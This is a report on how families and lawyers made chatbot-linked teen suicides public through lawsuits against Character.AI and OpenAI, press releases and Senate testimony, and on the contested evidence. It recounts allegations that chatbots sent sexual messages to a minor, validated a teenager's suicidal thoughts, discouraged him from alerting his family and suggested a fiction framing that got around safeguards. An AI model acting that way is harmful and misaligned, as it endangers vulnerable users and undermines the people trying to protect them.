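# How bereaved families and their lawyers made chatbot-linked deaths public

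## Who went public, and by what routes?

Since 2024, families have sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT in American courts over the suicides of relatives who had confided in the chatbots. Character.AI is a companion chatbot app, on which people chat with an AI that plays a friend, partner or other character created by the company or other users. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people use it in the same way. Two families did most to bring these deaths to public attention in the United States. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. A small group of lawyers and advocacy organisations helped both families take their cases to the courts, the press and Congress.

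### The two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023, according to a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia. Her account appears in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, an ABA Journal article for lawyers. She says that during 2023 Sewell quit the junior varsity basketball team, his grades dropped and he kept to his room. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia discovered only after his death that he had a relationship with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*.

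Adam Raine was 16, the third of four siblings in a family in Orange County, California. His parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), dates his death by suicide to 11 April 2025. Adam used the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT, at first for help with homework. His father told senators how he and Adam's mother found the chats, in testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and when they got into Adam's phone after his death, they expected to find cyberbullying or an online dare gone wrong.

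Both families brought wrongful-death suits, which are civil claims by relatives that someone's fault caused a death. Such a suit opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's unproven allegations. They also relied on product liability law, which holds makers responsible for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Many suits never reach a verdict. Some end in a settlement between the parties, often on undisclosed terms. Others go to arbitration, a private alternative to a public trial that companies often require in their terms of service.

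### The lawyers and their partners

Garcia is a lawyer, but two outside organisations brought her case. One of them, Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle, opened in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people. The firm treats apps as defective products, which matters because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. Garcia argues that Section 230 does not apply to her claims.

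Her other representative was the Tech Justice Law Project, now Tech Justice Law, which Meetali Jain directs from Washington. It combines lawsuits with advocacy and works with lawyers, policy specialists, digital rights organisations and technologists.

The Raines' lead firm, Edelson PC, is a commercial practice that represents plaintiffs in technology and privacy cases. The firm says its founder, Jay Edelson, has won more than $5 billion in verdicts and settlements as lead counsel. It works on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless they win. It also employs technologists and investigators to test AI systems. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the design of digital products, supplied technical expertise for the Raines' suit.

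Both cases began with Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project. Its role in the Raine case is described in a petition it filed with Bergman's firm in November 2025. The petition accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a ruling on how to manage the ChatGPT lawsuits. According to the petition, the organisation investigated and began preparing the first suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, basing it largely on the findings and claims of the Character.AI litigation. It then filed the suit jointly with Edelson PC. By the time of the petition, it had left the Raine case and Edelson PC was acting alone.

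On 6 November 2025, Jain and Bergman filed seven suits of their own against OpenAI in California, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Four were about deaths, and the other three came from living users who said ChatGPT had harmed their mental health.

### Garcia's complaint and its coverage

Bergman's and Jain's organisations began investigating chatbot harms in July 2024, about three months before Garcia filed her complaint. She sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability, negligence, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. Google spokesman José Castañeda told the ABA Journal that the two companies are unrelated and that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

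Complaints are ordinarily public, and this one contained screenshots of Sewell's chats, so reporters could quote the conversations from a court document. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that *The New York Times* broke the story on 23 October 2024. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, lists some of the later coverage on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*: articles in the *Guardian* and Tech Policy Press, reports by NBC News and the BBC, and a *Time* profile that presented Garcia as an activist. Garcia also founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which raises awareness of the possible dangers of chatbots.

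Tech Justice Law, judging its own case, credits the lawsuit and Garcia's advocacy outside the courtroom with starting a "reckoning" over chatbot design. There is direct evidence of at least one smaller effect. Another mother, who sued Character.AI the same autumn, told the Senate that learning about Garcia gave her the courage to begin.

### The ruling of May 2025

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. To decide such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, without weighing evidence.

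On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway granted the motion in part but let most of the suit proceed, including the counts of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment. She also allowed claims that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Conway made no finding on whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

The ruling drew the most notice for its treatment of free speech. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce and that users have a right to receive it. The company compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed a song for their son's suicide. Conway said she was "not prepared" to rule that the output was protected speech. She described it as words strung together by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that underlies these chatbots.

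Accounts of this passage differ on how much the judge decided. Tech Justice Law reads it as concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. Conway's words, as the ABA Journal reports them, support only the narrower reading that she declined to give the company constitutional protection at an early stage of the case. Garcia was also cautious, telling the Senate that the court had rejected the argument "so far". The ruling was still useful to other families because it showed that a suit of this kind could survive a first challenge.

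### The Raines' launch

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on Tuesday 26 August 2025. The family and their lawyers sought publicity from the first day. The lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), linked to the full complaint and to photographs of the family. Reporters could request interviews through an address at Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. The release included statements from Matthew Raine, Edelson, Jain and Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology. It also announced the Adam Raine Foundation, which the family had set up to educate teenagers and parents about the risks of AI and to work for safer systems.

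Journalists therefore had the allegations, pictures, quotations and a contact within hours of the filing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) appeared the same day and described the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI, following the one against Character.AI. OpenAI responded on its website that it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, and acknowledged that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

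In Garcia's first coverage, in October 2024, the lawyers had to explain what a companion chatbot was and why anyone would sue over one. By the time of the August 2025 release, they had a precedent and a federal ruling, and hundreds of millions of people used the product at issue every week.

### The Senate hearing

Three weeks after the Raines filed, on 16 September 2025, both families appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the hearing. The senior Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois, remarked that he and Hawley rarely agreed. In his opening statement, Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm caused by their systems.

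Hawley swore in five witnesses and gave each five minutes. Three were parents: Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from East Texas who testified as Jane Doe. Her son had survived and was living in a residential treatment centre. She had sued Character.AI anonymously the previous autumn, and Hawley believed she had never spoken in a public forum before. By her account, the company had forced her case into arbitration, so the hearing was one place where she could still speak publicly.

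The two expert witnesses testified after the parents. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, reported on its safety tests of chatbots. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology strategy and integration at the American Psychological Association, spoke about child development.

No company representative testified, so the parents' accounts went unanswered at the hearing. Hawley said that the subcommittee had invited representatives of "the companies", but the only person he named was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom none of the three parents was suing. His remarks don't make clear whether OpenAI or Character.AI was invited.

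Edelson PC says that it represented the Raine family in the Senate testimony as well. The hearing put material from the litigation into the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record, where Garcia's written statement and its attachments take up nearly 280 pages.

### The litigation in December 2026

The Raines' suit is now one of many. In November 2025, Bergman's and Jain's clients petitioned the California courts to coordinate the ChatGPT cases. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and rules on shared legal questions, but the families do not have to share a trial.

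OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams in another Edelson PC case. Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and paused all the cases, including the first one filed, until a coordinating judge took over. His order covers 12 suits. The count of 13 in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) probably includes another suit that the plaintiffs had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

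The group has since grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a 1 December report in The San Francisco Focal. The Focal is a small local site, so the number may not be exact. The court does not appear to have announced a trial date for the Raines' case. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability. The families reply that design choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects.

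On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, brought one of them. The announcement (Tech Justice Law, 2026) was much like the one for the Raine suit, with links to the complaint and a statement from Habib.

The attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI, on the same day as Habib (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Florida had sued in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and they can press it whether or not any bereaved family wins its own case.

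Garcia and the companies she sued settled in January 2026, and on 12 October Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company attributed its failure to high development costs. It is hard to say how much the families contributed to the bankruptcy. Disney has offered $20 million for what CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes as a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December 2026, and said it would wind down the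 platform if no bidder would keep it running.

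## What reasons did the families and their lawyers give?

The families said they went public mainly to warn other parents, hold a company to account, change the law and give some meaning to what happened to their children. Their lawyers shared several of these aims and also wanted a concrete case to test the law on AI. Most of the statements combine these aims, although different aims can call for different actions.

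### Garcia's decision

Megan Garcia sued about eight months after her son Sewell died. The next month, in November 2024, she described the decision in People's *Why Grieving Family Went Public with Teen’s Addiction to AI Bot*. She had taken three months off from her law practice, unable to sleep or eat, and had spent months deciding whether to share his story. She hesitated mainly because of Sewell's privacy. "I'm still his mother and I want to protect him, even in death," she told the magazine.

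Going public would mean showing strangers the chats and journal of Garcia's son, Sewell. Garcia sometimes felt guilty just reading the chats herself, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, a New York Times Magazine article (Barron, 2025). She became convinced that telling the story was right because Sewell had done nothing wrong and "was just a boy". She also asked herself whether she wanted to prove to the world that she was the best mother, and decided that she didn't. She wanted to make parents aware of the app so that they could look at their children's phones and prevent another death.

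That aim fits her own family's experience. Sewell's parents had his passcode and went through his social media, Barron writes, but they missed Character.AI because they did not know to look for it. A warning might have helped them, though it might not have been enough for every family. Several mothers told Garcia that they had found the app months earlier and tried to block it, but their children still reached it on friends' phones or through gaps in a school firewall.

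Garcia approached the lawyers herself. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast transcript *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Meetali Jain recalled that Garcia emailed her about two months after Sewell's death. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) dates the first contact to May 2024. According to Jain, Garcia already saw a lawsuit as only one part of a larger effort and wanted above all to reach parents around the world.

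### The Raines' reasons

In his *Written Testimony* (2025), Matthew Raine said that he and his wife Maria had come to Washington because they were convinced that Adam's death was avoidable and believed that thousands of other teenagers using ChatGPT could be in similar danger.

Both beliefs came partly from how they learned of the chats. They got into Adam's phone about a week after he died, while looking for something else. Raine told senators that they "only found out by chance". He said that OpenAI's systems flag messages about self-harm internally, but that the company does not alert parents, the authorities or regulators. If so, other bereaved families may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

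To show the scale of the danger, Raine cited an interview in which Sam Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. This rough estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, or how many it helped for a time.

Raine argued that Adam's death was avoidable, partly because of how OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the version Adam used. Citing press reports, he said the company had cut months of safety testing to one week to get ahead of a competing Google product. His one request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o that day.

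Under questioning from senators, he called parental controls the "very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old as it had to his son, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record. He also argued that OpenAI could fix the problem, since ChatGPT already refused to continue some politically sensitive conversations. Asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, he said the technology was too dangerous for that.

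### Jane Doe and the arbitration dispute

The Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe had a living son to protect. She and another mother sued Character.AI under their initials in December 2024. In her written statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), she said she had stayed anonymous for her family's privacy but was now coming forward because she taught her children to stand up for what is right, even when it is frightening. In written answers that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published after the hearing, she said she also felt compelled to help parents who might not know what this technology was or what part it played in their children's lives.

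Doe also objected to how Character.AI had responded to her suit. In March 2025 the company asked the court to send the case to arbitration, in a motion that she attached to her testimony. It argued that her son had accepted its terms of service when he opened an account on 1 July 2023, by ticking a box beneath a link to them. Those terms required arbitration of all disputes and let the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration clause was enforceable. American law generally lets minors cancel contracts, but under the company's reading an arbitrator would decide whether a 15-year-old could cancel this clause.

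Jain and Matthew Bergman, who signed Doe's written answers as her lawyers, gave the family's account of what followed:

- The family agreed to go to arbitration because Character.AI could otherwise have appealed, which would have taken longer.
- The company then delayed paying the arbitrator's fees.
- It required the son to give a deposition, which is sworn questioning before a trial, and asked him no more than ten minutes' worth of questions. Doe testified that he was in a mental health institution at the time and that his care team had advised against it.
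- The arbitrator found that the clause did not bind him, and the case went back to court about ten months after it began.

Doe objected to both the delay and the secrecy. In her written answers, she pointed out that hearings, evidence and even the final award stay confidential. She told senators that the company had tried to silence her.

In the best-known part of her testimony, Doe said Character.AI was relying on a contract that capped its liability at $100. Hawley then asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. A Character.AI spokesperson said in Ars Technica's *After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* that the company had never offered Doe $100 or asserted that its liability in her case was limited to $100.

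ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, a third-party record of the company's terms, lists such a cap, set at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. Doe may therefore have been right about the contract even if the company never invoked the cap against her. The claim that Character.AI made her an offer has much less support, because her prepared statement mentions only a cap and the word "offered" came from Hawley.

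### What the lawyers wanted

Jain had been looking for a case like Garcia's. She said on the podcast that public debate about AI had been mostly hypothetical, and that her organisation was waiting for a concrete example of harm. It expected the first one to involve a child. When Garcia emailed, Jain phoned her and knew "within minutes" that this was the case she had been looking for.

She wanted much more than compensation for one family. She wanted companies to install safeguards before releasing chatbots, and she raised the idea of a moratorium on chatbots for children under 18. She hoped the courts would narrow the protection that Section 230 and the First Amendment give technology companies. She was also considering disgorgement, a remedy that makes a defendant give up what it gained by wrongdoing. This could require Character.AI to delete the data it had collected from young users, or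 even to destroy the model it had trained on that data.

Jain also planned to pursue these aims outside court, by speaking to legislators and regulators and by "creating narrative about the case". She wanted grieving parents to speak out together, as they had in campaigns about social media. The families' publicity was therefore part of the legal strategy from the start. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports Jain's estimate that, by July 2026, around 250 people had contacted her organisation about harms they attributed to chatbots.

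Bergman cited public health, telling People magazine that Character.AI was a risk to young people and that he feared more deaths until the company shut it down. In the complaint they filed for Doe, he and Jain also asked the court to take the app offline until the company had fixed its defects.

His colleague Laura Marquez-Garrett spent about twenty years at large law firms and left a mostly defence practice in January 2022. The Social Media Victims Law Center says Marquez-Garrett left to help hold social media companies accountable for harm to children and families. It credits Marquez-Garrett with filing more than 1,200 complaints against technology companies since then.

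Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, focused on OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4o. After the filing, he wrote on X that the family expected to show a jury evidence that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release. A trial about that decision would examine what the company knew and why it went ahead.

An article by Lawdragon (2026), which Edelson's firm carries on its website, connects the case to a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025 and described as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had released the update only a week earlier, after Adam's death, so it cannot have affected him. At most, the episode supports the broader argument that OpenAI had trouble controlling how agreeable the model was.

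### Where the aims pull apart

The journalist Laura Reiley warned others through an essay rather than a lawsuit. The New York Times published *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* on 18 August 2025, eight days before the Raines sued. Reiley's daughter Sophie, who was 29, had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Reiley wrote that Harry had not killed Sophie and had given her some sensible advice, including to seek professional help. But she complained that the chatbot had made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was. Harry was not bound by the rules that can require human therapists to act when a patient's life is in danger.

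Reiley could describe the chatbot as one influence among several because she had nothing to prove in court. Plaintiffs in a wrongful-death suit have to blame the defendant, which encourages stronger language. Matthew Raine told senators that ChatGPT "ultimately took" his son's life. Jain was more measured on the podcast, saying that nobody on Garcia's side disputed that other factors may have played a part in Sewell's life. A lawsuit does let a family demand a company's internal documents, which an essay cannot do.

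Warning parents to check their children's phones can also make it harder to hold companies to account, because a company can reply that safety is the parents' job. In her written answers, Doe argued that technology companies should not be able to push the work of childproofing their products onto parents. She had used parental controls and screen-time limits, kept her son off social media, and relied on an app-store rating that presented Character.AI as suitable from age 12. Her demand for safer products is compatible with Garcia's advice to look at phones, but following that advice does not require companies to change anything.

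The clearest conflict is between settling a case and using it to change the law. Garcia sued for damages and for changes to Character.AI's product. The judge had set a trial for November 2026, and Barron expected an appeal whichever side won, possibly as far as the Supreme Court. An appeal could have produced a binding decision on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The January 2026 settlement ended that possibility and the chance for a jury to hear the evidence in public. It also spared Garcia a trial over her son's death and years of appeals, with no certainty of winning.

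Doe spent most of a year trying to get her case out of a private process and back into open court, but it also seems to have ended in a private settlement. Character.AI told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors, which, as worded, includes hers.

Giving the death a meaning is a reason that depends less on what happens in court. "His story can mean something," Garcia told the Senate, explaining that it could mean Congress had stood up for children and forced technology companies to put safety and transparency before profit. Whether it comes to mean that depends largely on legislators. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont told the parents at the same hearing that they were having an impact, but said he did not know when, how or whether relief would come.

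Garcia and Doe also hoped to help save just one life, even without a verdict or a new law. Doe told the senators that this would make testifying worth it, and Jain said that Garcia felt the same about saving one more child.

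## What did they disclose, and what is disputed or still hidden?

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine gave the Senate similar accounts. Each described an ordinary, loved son, a chatbot that became his confidant while his parents knew little about it, and a company in a hurry. The table compares their statements in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record.

| | Megan Garcia | Matthew Raine |
|---|---|---|
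| The child | Sewell wanted to build rockets, loved music and made his siblings laugh | Adam threw himself into basketball, martial arts and books, and was known as a prankster |
| What the parents noticed | He withdrew and his grades fell, but they did not know about the chatbot | They thought ChatGPT was a study tool and had no idea he was suicidal |
| What the product became | A romantic partner and, at times, a supposed psychotherapist | A homework helper that turned into his closest companion |
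| The company's conduct | A "reckless race for profit and market share" | Months of safety testing cut to one week to beat competitors |
| Closing appeal | Congress should act as it had on tobacco, seat belts and unsafe toys | OpenAI should guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o |

Both parents wanted senators to see a danger to any family, and Raine said that Adam "could be anyone's child". With five minutes to speak, they had little time to describe anything else about the boys' lives. The Raines had told The New York Times more in August 2025, in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*. They described a rough patch and a long-running illness that had led Adam to switch to online schooling. Jonathan Singer, a suicide-prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told the newspaper that people think about ending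 their lives for many reasons and that "it's rarely one thing".

The two parents alleged different harms. Garcia's central allegation was sexual grooming. She attached explicit messages to her written statement and said that an adult who sent them to a child would be in prison. She also testified that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was an AI or that he needed to talk to a human. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Character.AI denied her allegations in court. Raine alleged that ChatGPT had validated Adam's darkest thoughts, drawn him away from his family and coached him towards suicide.

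The parents also remembered the warning signs differently. Garcia had watched Sewell lose interest in hiking, fishing and playing with his little brothers. Raine called Adam's death a complete shock. Adam had been avoiding him for about the last month, but Raine had assumed his son was angry. He saw this as a warning sign only in hindsight.

Garcia appealed to Congress and left the form of the law open, while Raine appealed mainly to one company. In October 2025, in written answers to senators printed in Booker and Raine's *Questions for the Record*, Raine also asked Congress to call Sam Altman to testify, require safety testing and impose penalties. He said that ChatGPT should never discuss self-harm with minors.

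OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o when Raine asked. It had removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because people missed it. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, five months after the hearing. It said that few users still chose the model, but it did not concede that the model was unsafe.

### The figure of 1,275

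Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, "six times more often" than Adam. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers compare the 1,275 mentions with 213 by Adam between September 2024 and his death on 11 April 2025. The ratio is 5.99, so Raine's arithmetic is right if "six times more" means six times as many. The original complaint contained the same two figures, which Fortune (2025) reported the day after the Raines sued.

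It is less clear who did the counting. The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems tracked the figures in real time, but Raine, in his written answers, attributes the 1,275 to "our analysis of the chats". His version is more likely, because the numbers were already in the first complaint, before OpenAI had to hand over any evidence. In its public statement on the case, OpenAI objects to how the family selected the chats but does not challenge the count.

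Some press reports give a much higher ratio. *Chatbots under lens*, a news item based on a Washington Post analysis, puts it at up to 20 times. That figure is a peak from the final weeks of the conversations and counts other words besides "suicide". The family's figure is an average for that word alone over about seven months, so both can be correct.

Neither ratio shows how ChatGPT used the word. A mention could be an offer of a suicide helpline, an expression of concern, a comment on a novel about suicide (Adam was reading one) or a sentence that encouraged him. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. If 100 such messages each contained the word once, they would make up about 8% of the 1,275 mentions, or about 24% if each contained it three times. The remaining mentions could be anything from sympathy to instruction.

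The ratio also depends on how much each side wrote. Tuquero quotes about 30 words from a message Adam sent in March 2025 and reports that ChatGPT's reply ran to 384 words, roughly twelve times as many. If every exchange had those proportions, ChatGPT would have used the word "suicide" about half as often as Adam per thousand words. One exchange cannot establish the typical length, but a system that writes much longer messages may well mention any subject more often than the person who raised it.

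A word count can also miss the most serious replies. In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT advised him against leaving it and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The reply, as the family quotes it, does not contain the word "suicide". The family's case depends far more on a few exchanges like this one than on the total word count.

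The complaint also includes figures on what OpenAI could have noticed. The lawyers say the company's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. They also say the same software gave a self-harm risk score of zero to the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died.

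### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its formal answer to the suit on 25 November 2025. In a statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the original complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It said its answer supplied this context, including "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances.

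OpenAI's main argument to the court is that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the filing, in which OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had sought information about suicide elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

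OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, bypassing its safeguards, or using it under the age of 18 without a parent's permission. The company said he had got around the warnings by claiming, for example, to be "building a character". It also cited the warning in its terms against relying on ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth", according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*.

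The Raines disclosed Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts in their amended complaint, filed in October 2025, a month before OpenAI's answer. In it, their lawyers at Edelson PC quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This supports OpenAI's chronology but does not defeat the suit, because California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it need not be the only one. The Raines believe that without ChatGPT their son would still be alive, though struggling and in need of help.

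The two sides disagree less about the helpline referrals than their public statements suggest. Matthew Raine saw helpline messages "again and again" when he first read the chats, according to the Oman Observer's reprint. In his written testimony, he called them "cursory hotline resources" that never stopped ChatGPT from engaging. He later told senators that many conversations about suicide had contained no referral and that the warnings eventually stopped.

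The exact number of referrals is uncertain. The Washington Post reported 74 suicide warnings in a December 2025 headline, which Currier (2025) reproduces on an ethics blog. OpenAI's total is higher, but it also includes advice to talk to trusted people, so the two counts may measure different things. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement. If he is right, even an accurate count of referrals would be weak evidence of whether they protected Adam.

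The family's strongest reply is to the claim that Adam evaded the safeguards. According to Raine, ChatGPT suggested the way around them by asking whether Adam wanted the information for writing or world-building. The New York Times described the exchange the same way. Jay Edelson called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and accused the company of blaming Adam for using the chatbot in ways it was programmed to handle. His colleague Eli Wade-Scott said OpenAI could not "get away from" ChatGPT's part in Adam's last night, when he said it gave Adam instructions and a final pep talk.

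OpenAI's earlier statements help the family here. When the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, wrote to staff that some of the responses to Adam showed "areas where our safeguards did not work as intended". According to the complaint, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, the kind of use in which OpenAI said its safeguards could weaken.

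The deeper disagreement is over why ChatGPT kept talking. Early versions refused to discuss self-harm. The Raines' lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed the model to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", because refusals reduced engagement. A member of OpenAI's safety team instead told The New York Times that experts had advised that continued dialogue might support people better, and that users found it jarring when the chatbot cut them off. The company therefore chose what the employee called a middle ground, in which ChatGPT shares crisis resources and keeps talking. Both motives may have played a part. OpenAI's internal records from that period would be better evidence of its reasons than the chats.

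### Who can read the chats

The public cannot yet check OpenAI's "full reading" against the family's excerpts because OpenAI filed the transcripts with the court under seal. OpenAI said it had also limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. On 17 December 2025 it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. Ten days later, The Washington Post reported that the full conversations in the ChatGPT death cases were still not public.

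The seal protects Adam's privacy, but it also shields OpenAI's summary from outside scrutiny. The Raines have also been selective about what they share. They declined to give The New York Times the full transcript in August 2025, and their lawyers later gave the Post an analysis of Adam's account. Parents have good reasons to withhold parts of such a record, including passages that could endanger other readers. Still, most of what the public knows about the chats comes from what each side has chosen to release.

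Matthew Raine objected to companies using fine print to hide evidence of harm to children. "Transparency and accountability must be the rule," he wrote to senators. Raine could read his son's conversations, but Garcia testified that she could not read all of Sewell's.

Garcia told the Senate she had learned through her lawsuit that Sewell wrote other messages in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them and referred to them in court filings, but she had not been allowed to see them. She said Character.AI claimed the messages were confidential trade secrets. Courts often let lawyers read material that a company calls confidential but bar their clients from it, which would explain why her lawyers could read the messages and she could not.

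A trade secret is normally business information, such as a formula or source code, that is valuable because competitors do not have it. It is hard to see what commercial secret a boy's own last words contain, though chat logs might reveal something about how a company's model behaves. Character.AI had no witness at the hearing to explain its reasoning. Garcia told senators that no parent should hear that a child's final thoughts "belong to any corporation".

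### What the families could not control

Going public exposed both families to consequences they had not chosen. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, citing the newspaper's report, quotes the request as covering "all documents relating to memorial services or events", including videos, photographs and eulogies.

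Such requests have a legal basis, because a wrongful-death claim puts the dead person's life and the family's loss at issue, and mourners might be able to testify about Adam's state of mind. But the request went well beyond the chats to cover how the family grieved, and their lawyers called it harassment. OpenAI said in its December update that it would seek only information relevant to the case, but did not mention the memorial.

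After Garcia told her son's story publicly, she lost control of his image. In March 2025 her lawyers said they had found several chatbots on Character.AI, the app she was suing, that imitated Sewell and used his photographs. The company removed them for breaking its rules. Garcia had made Sewell's name and face familiar to strangers, and the app let any of them create a character based on a real person. She had worried about his privacy before she went public, but she could hardly have foreseen that people would make chatbots of him.

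### The settlement of January 2026

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in Florida and four others in Texas, Colorado and New York. The parties did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or contributed to Sewell's death.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and Character.AI issued a joint statement that praised the company's safety steps. The company had in fact stopped letting under-18s converse directly with its chatbots in November 2025. But the law center had earlier asked a court to take the app offline. Opponents who have just settled have reasons to speak well of each other, so the praise is weak evidence that the product had become safe.

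A trial could have produced evidence for or against many of the complaint's allegations. Garcia's lawyers could have questioned Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas under oath about how quickly they launched the app and what they knew about its risks to children. Internal documents might have shown how the company tested its characters, why it presented the app as suitable from age 12, and what part Google played. Character.AI could have presented its own evidence about other influences on Sewell, and its lawyers could have cross-examined his mother.

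The trial might also have put Sewell's last messages before a jury in open court. The settlement terms are confidential, so the public does not know whether Garcia has been able to read the messages.

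## Should bereaved parents become advocacy figures?

An advocacy figure is a person whose own loss becomes a public argument for a law or a campaign. Megan Garcia and Matthew and Maria Raine have taken on that role, and their advocacy seems to have had some influence on two California laws. The main objections concern how much a family's story can prove, how telling it affects the child's privacy, and who else uses it. These objections are better reasons for parents to campaign carefully than for excluding them.

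### Influence on legislation

At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Richard Durbin recalled that when he chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, its most conservative and most liberal members voted unanimously to act on children's safety online. According to the committee's record, he credited families who described their tragedies, so that "what was an issue far away came close to home".

Senate support has not been enough to change federal law, however. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media companies to design safer platforms, passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then failed in the House.

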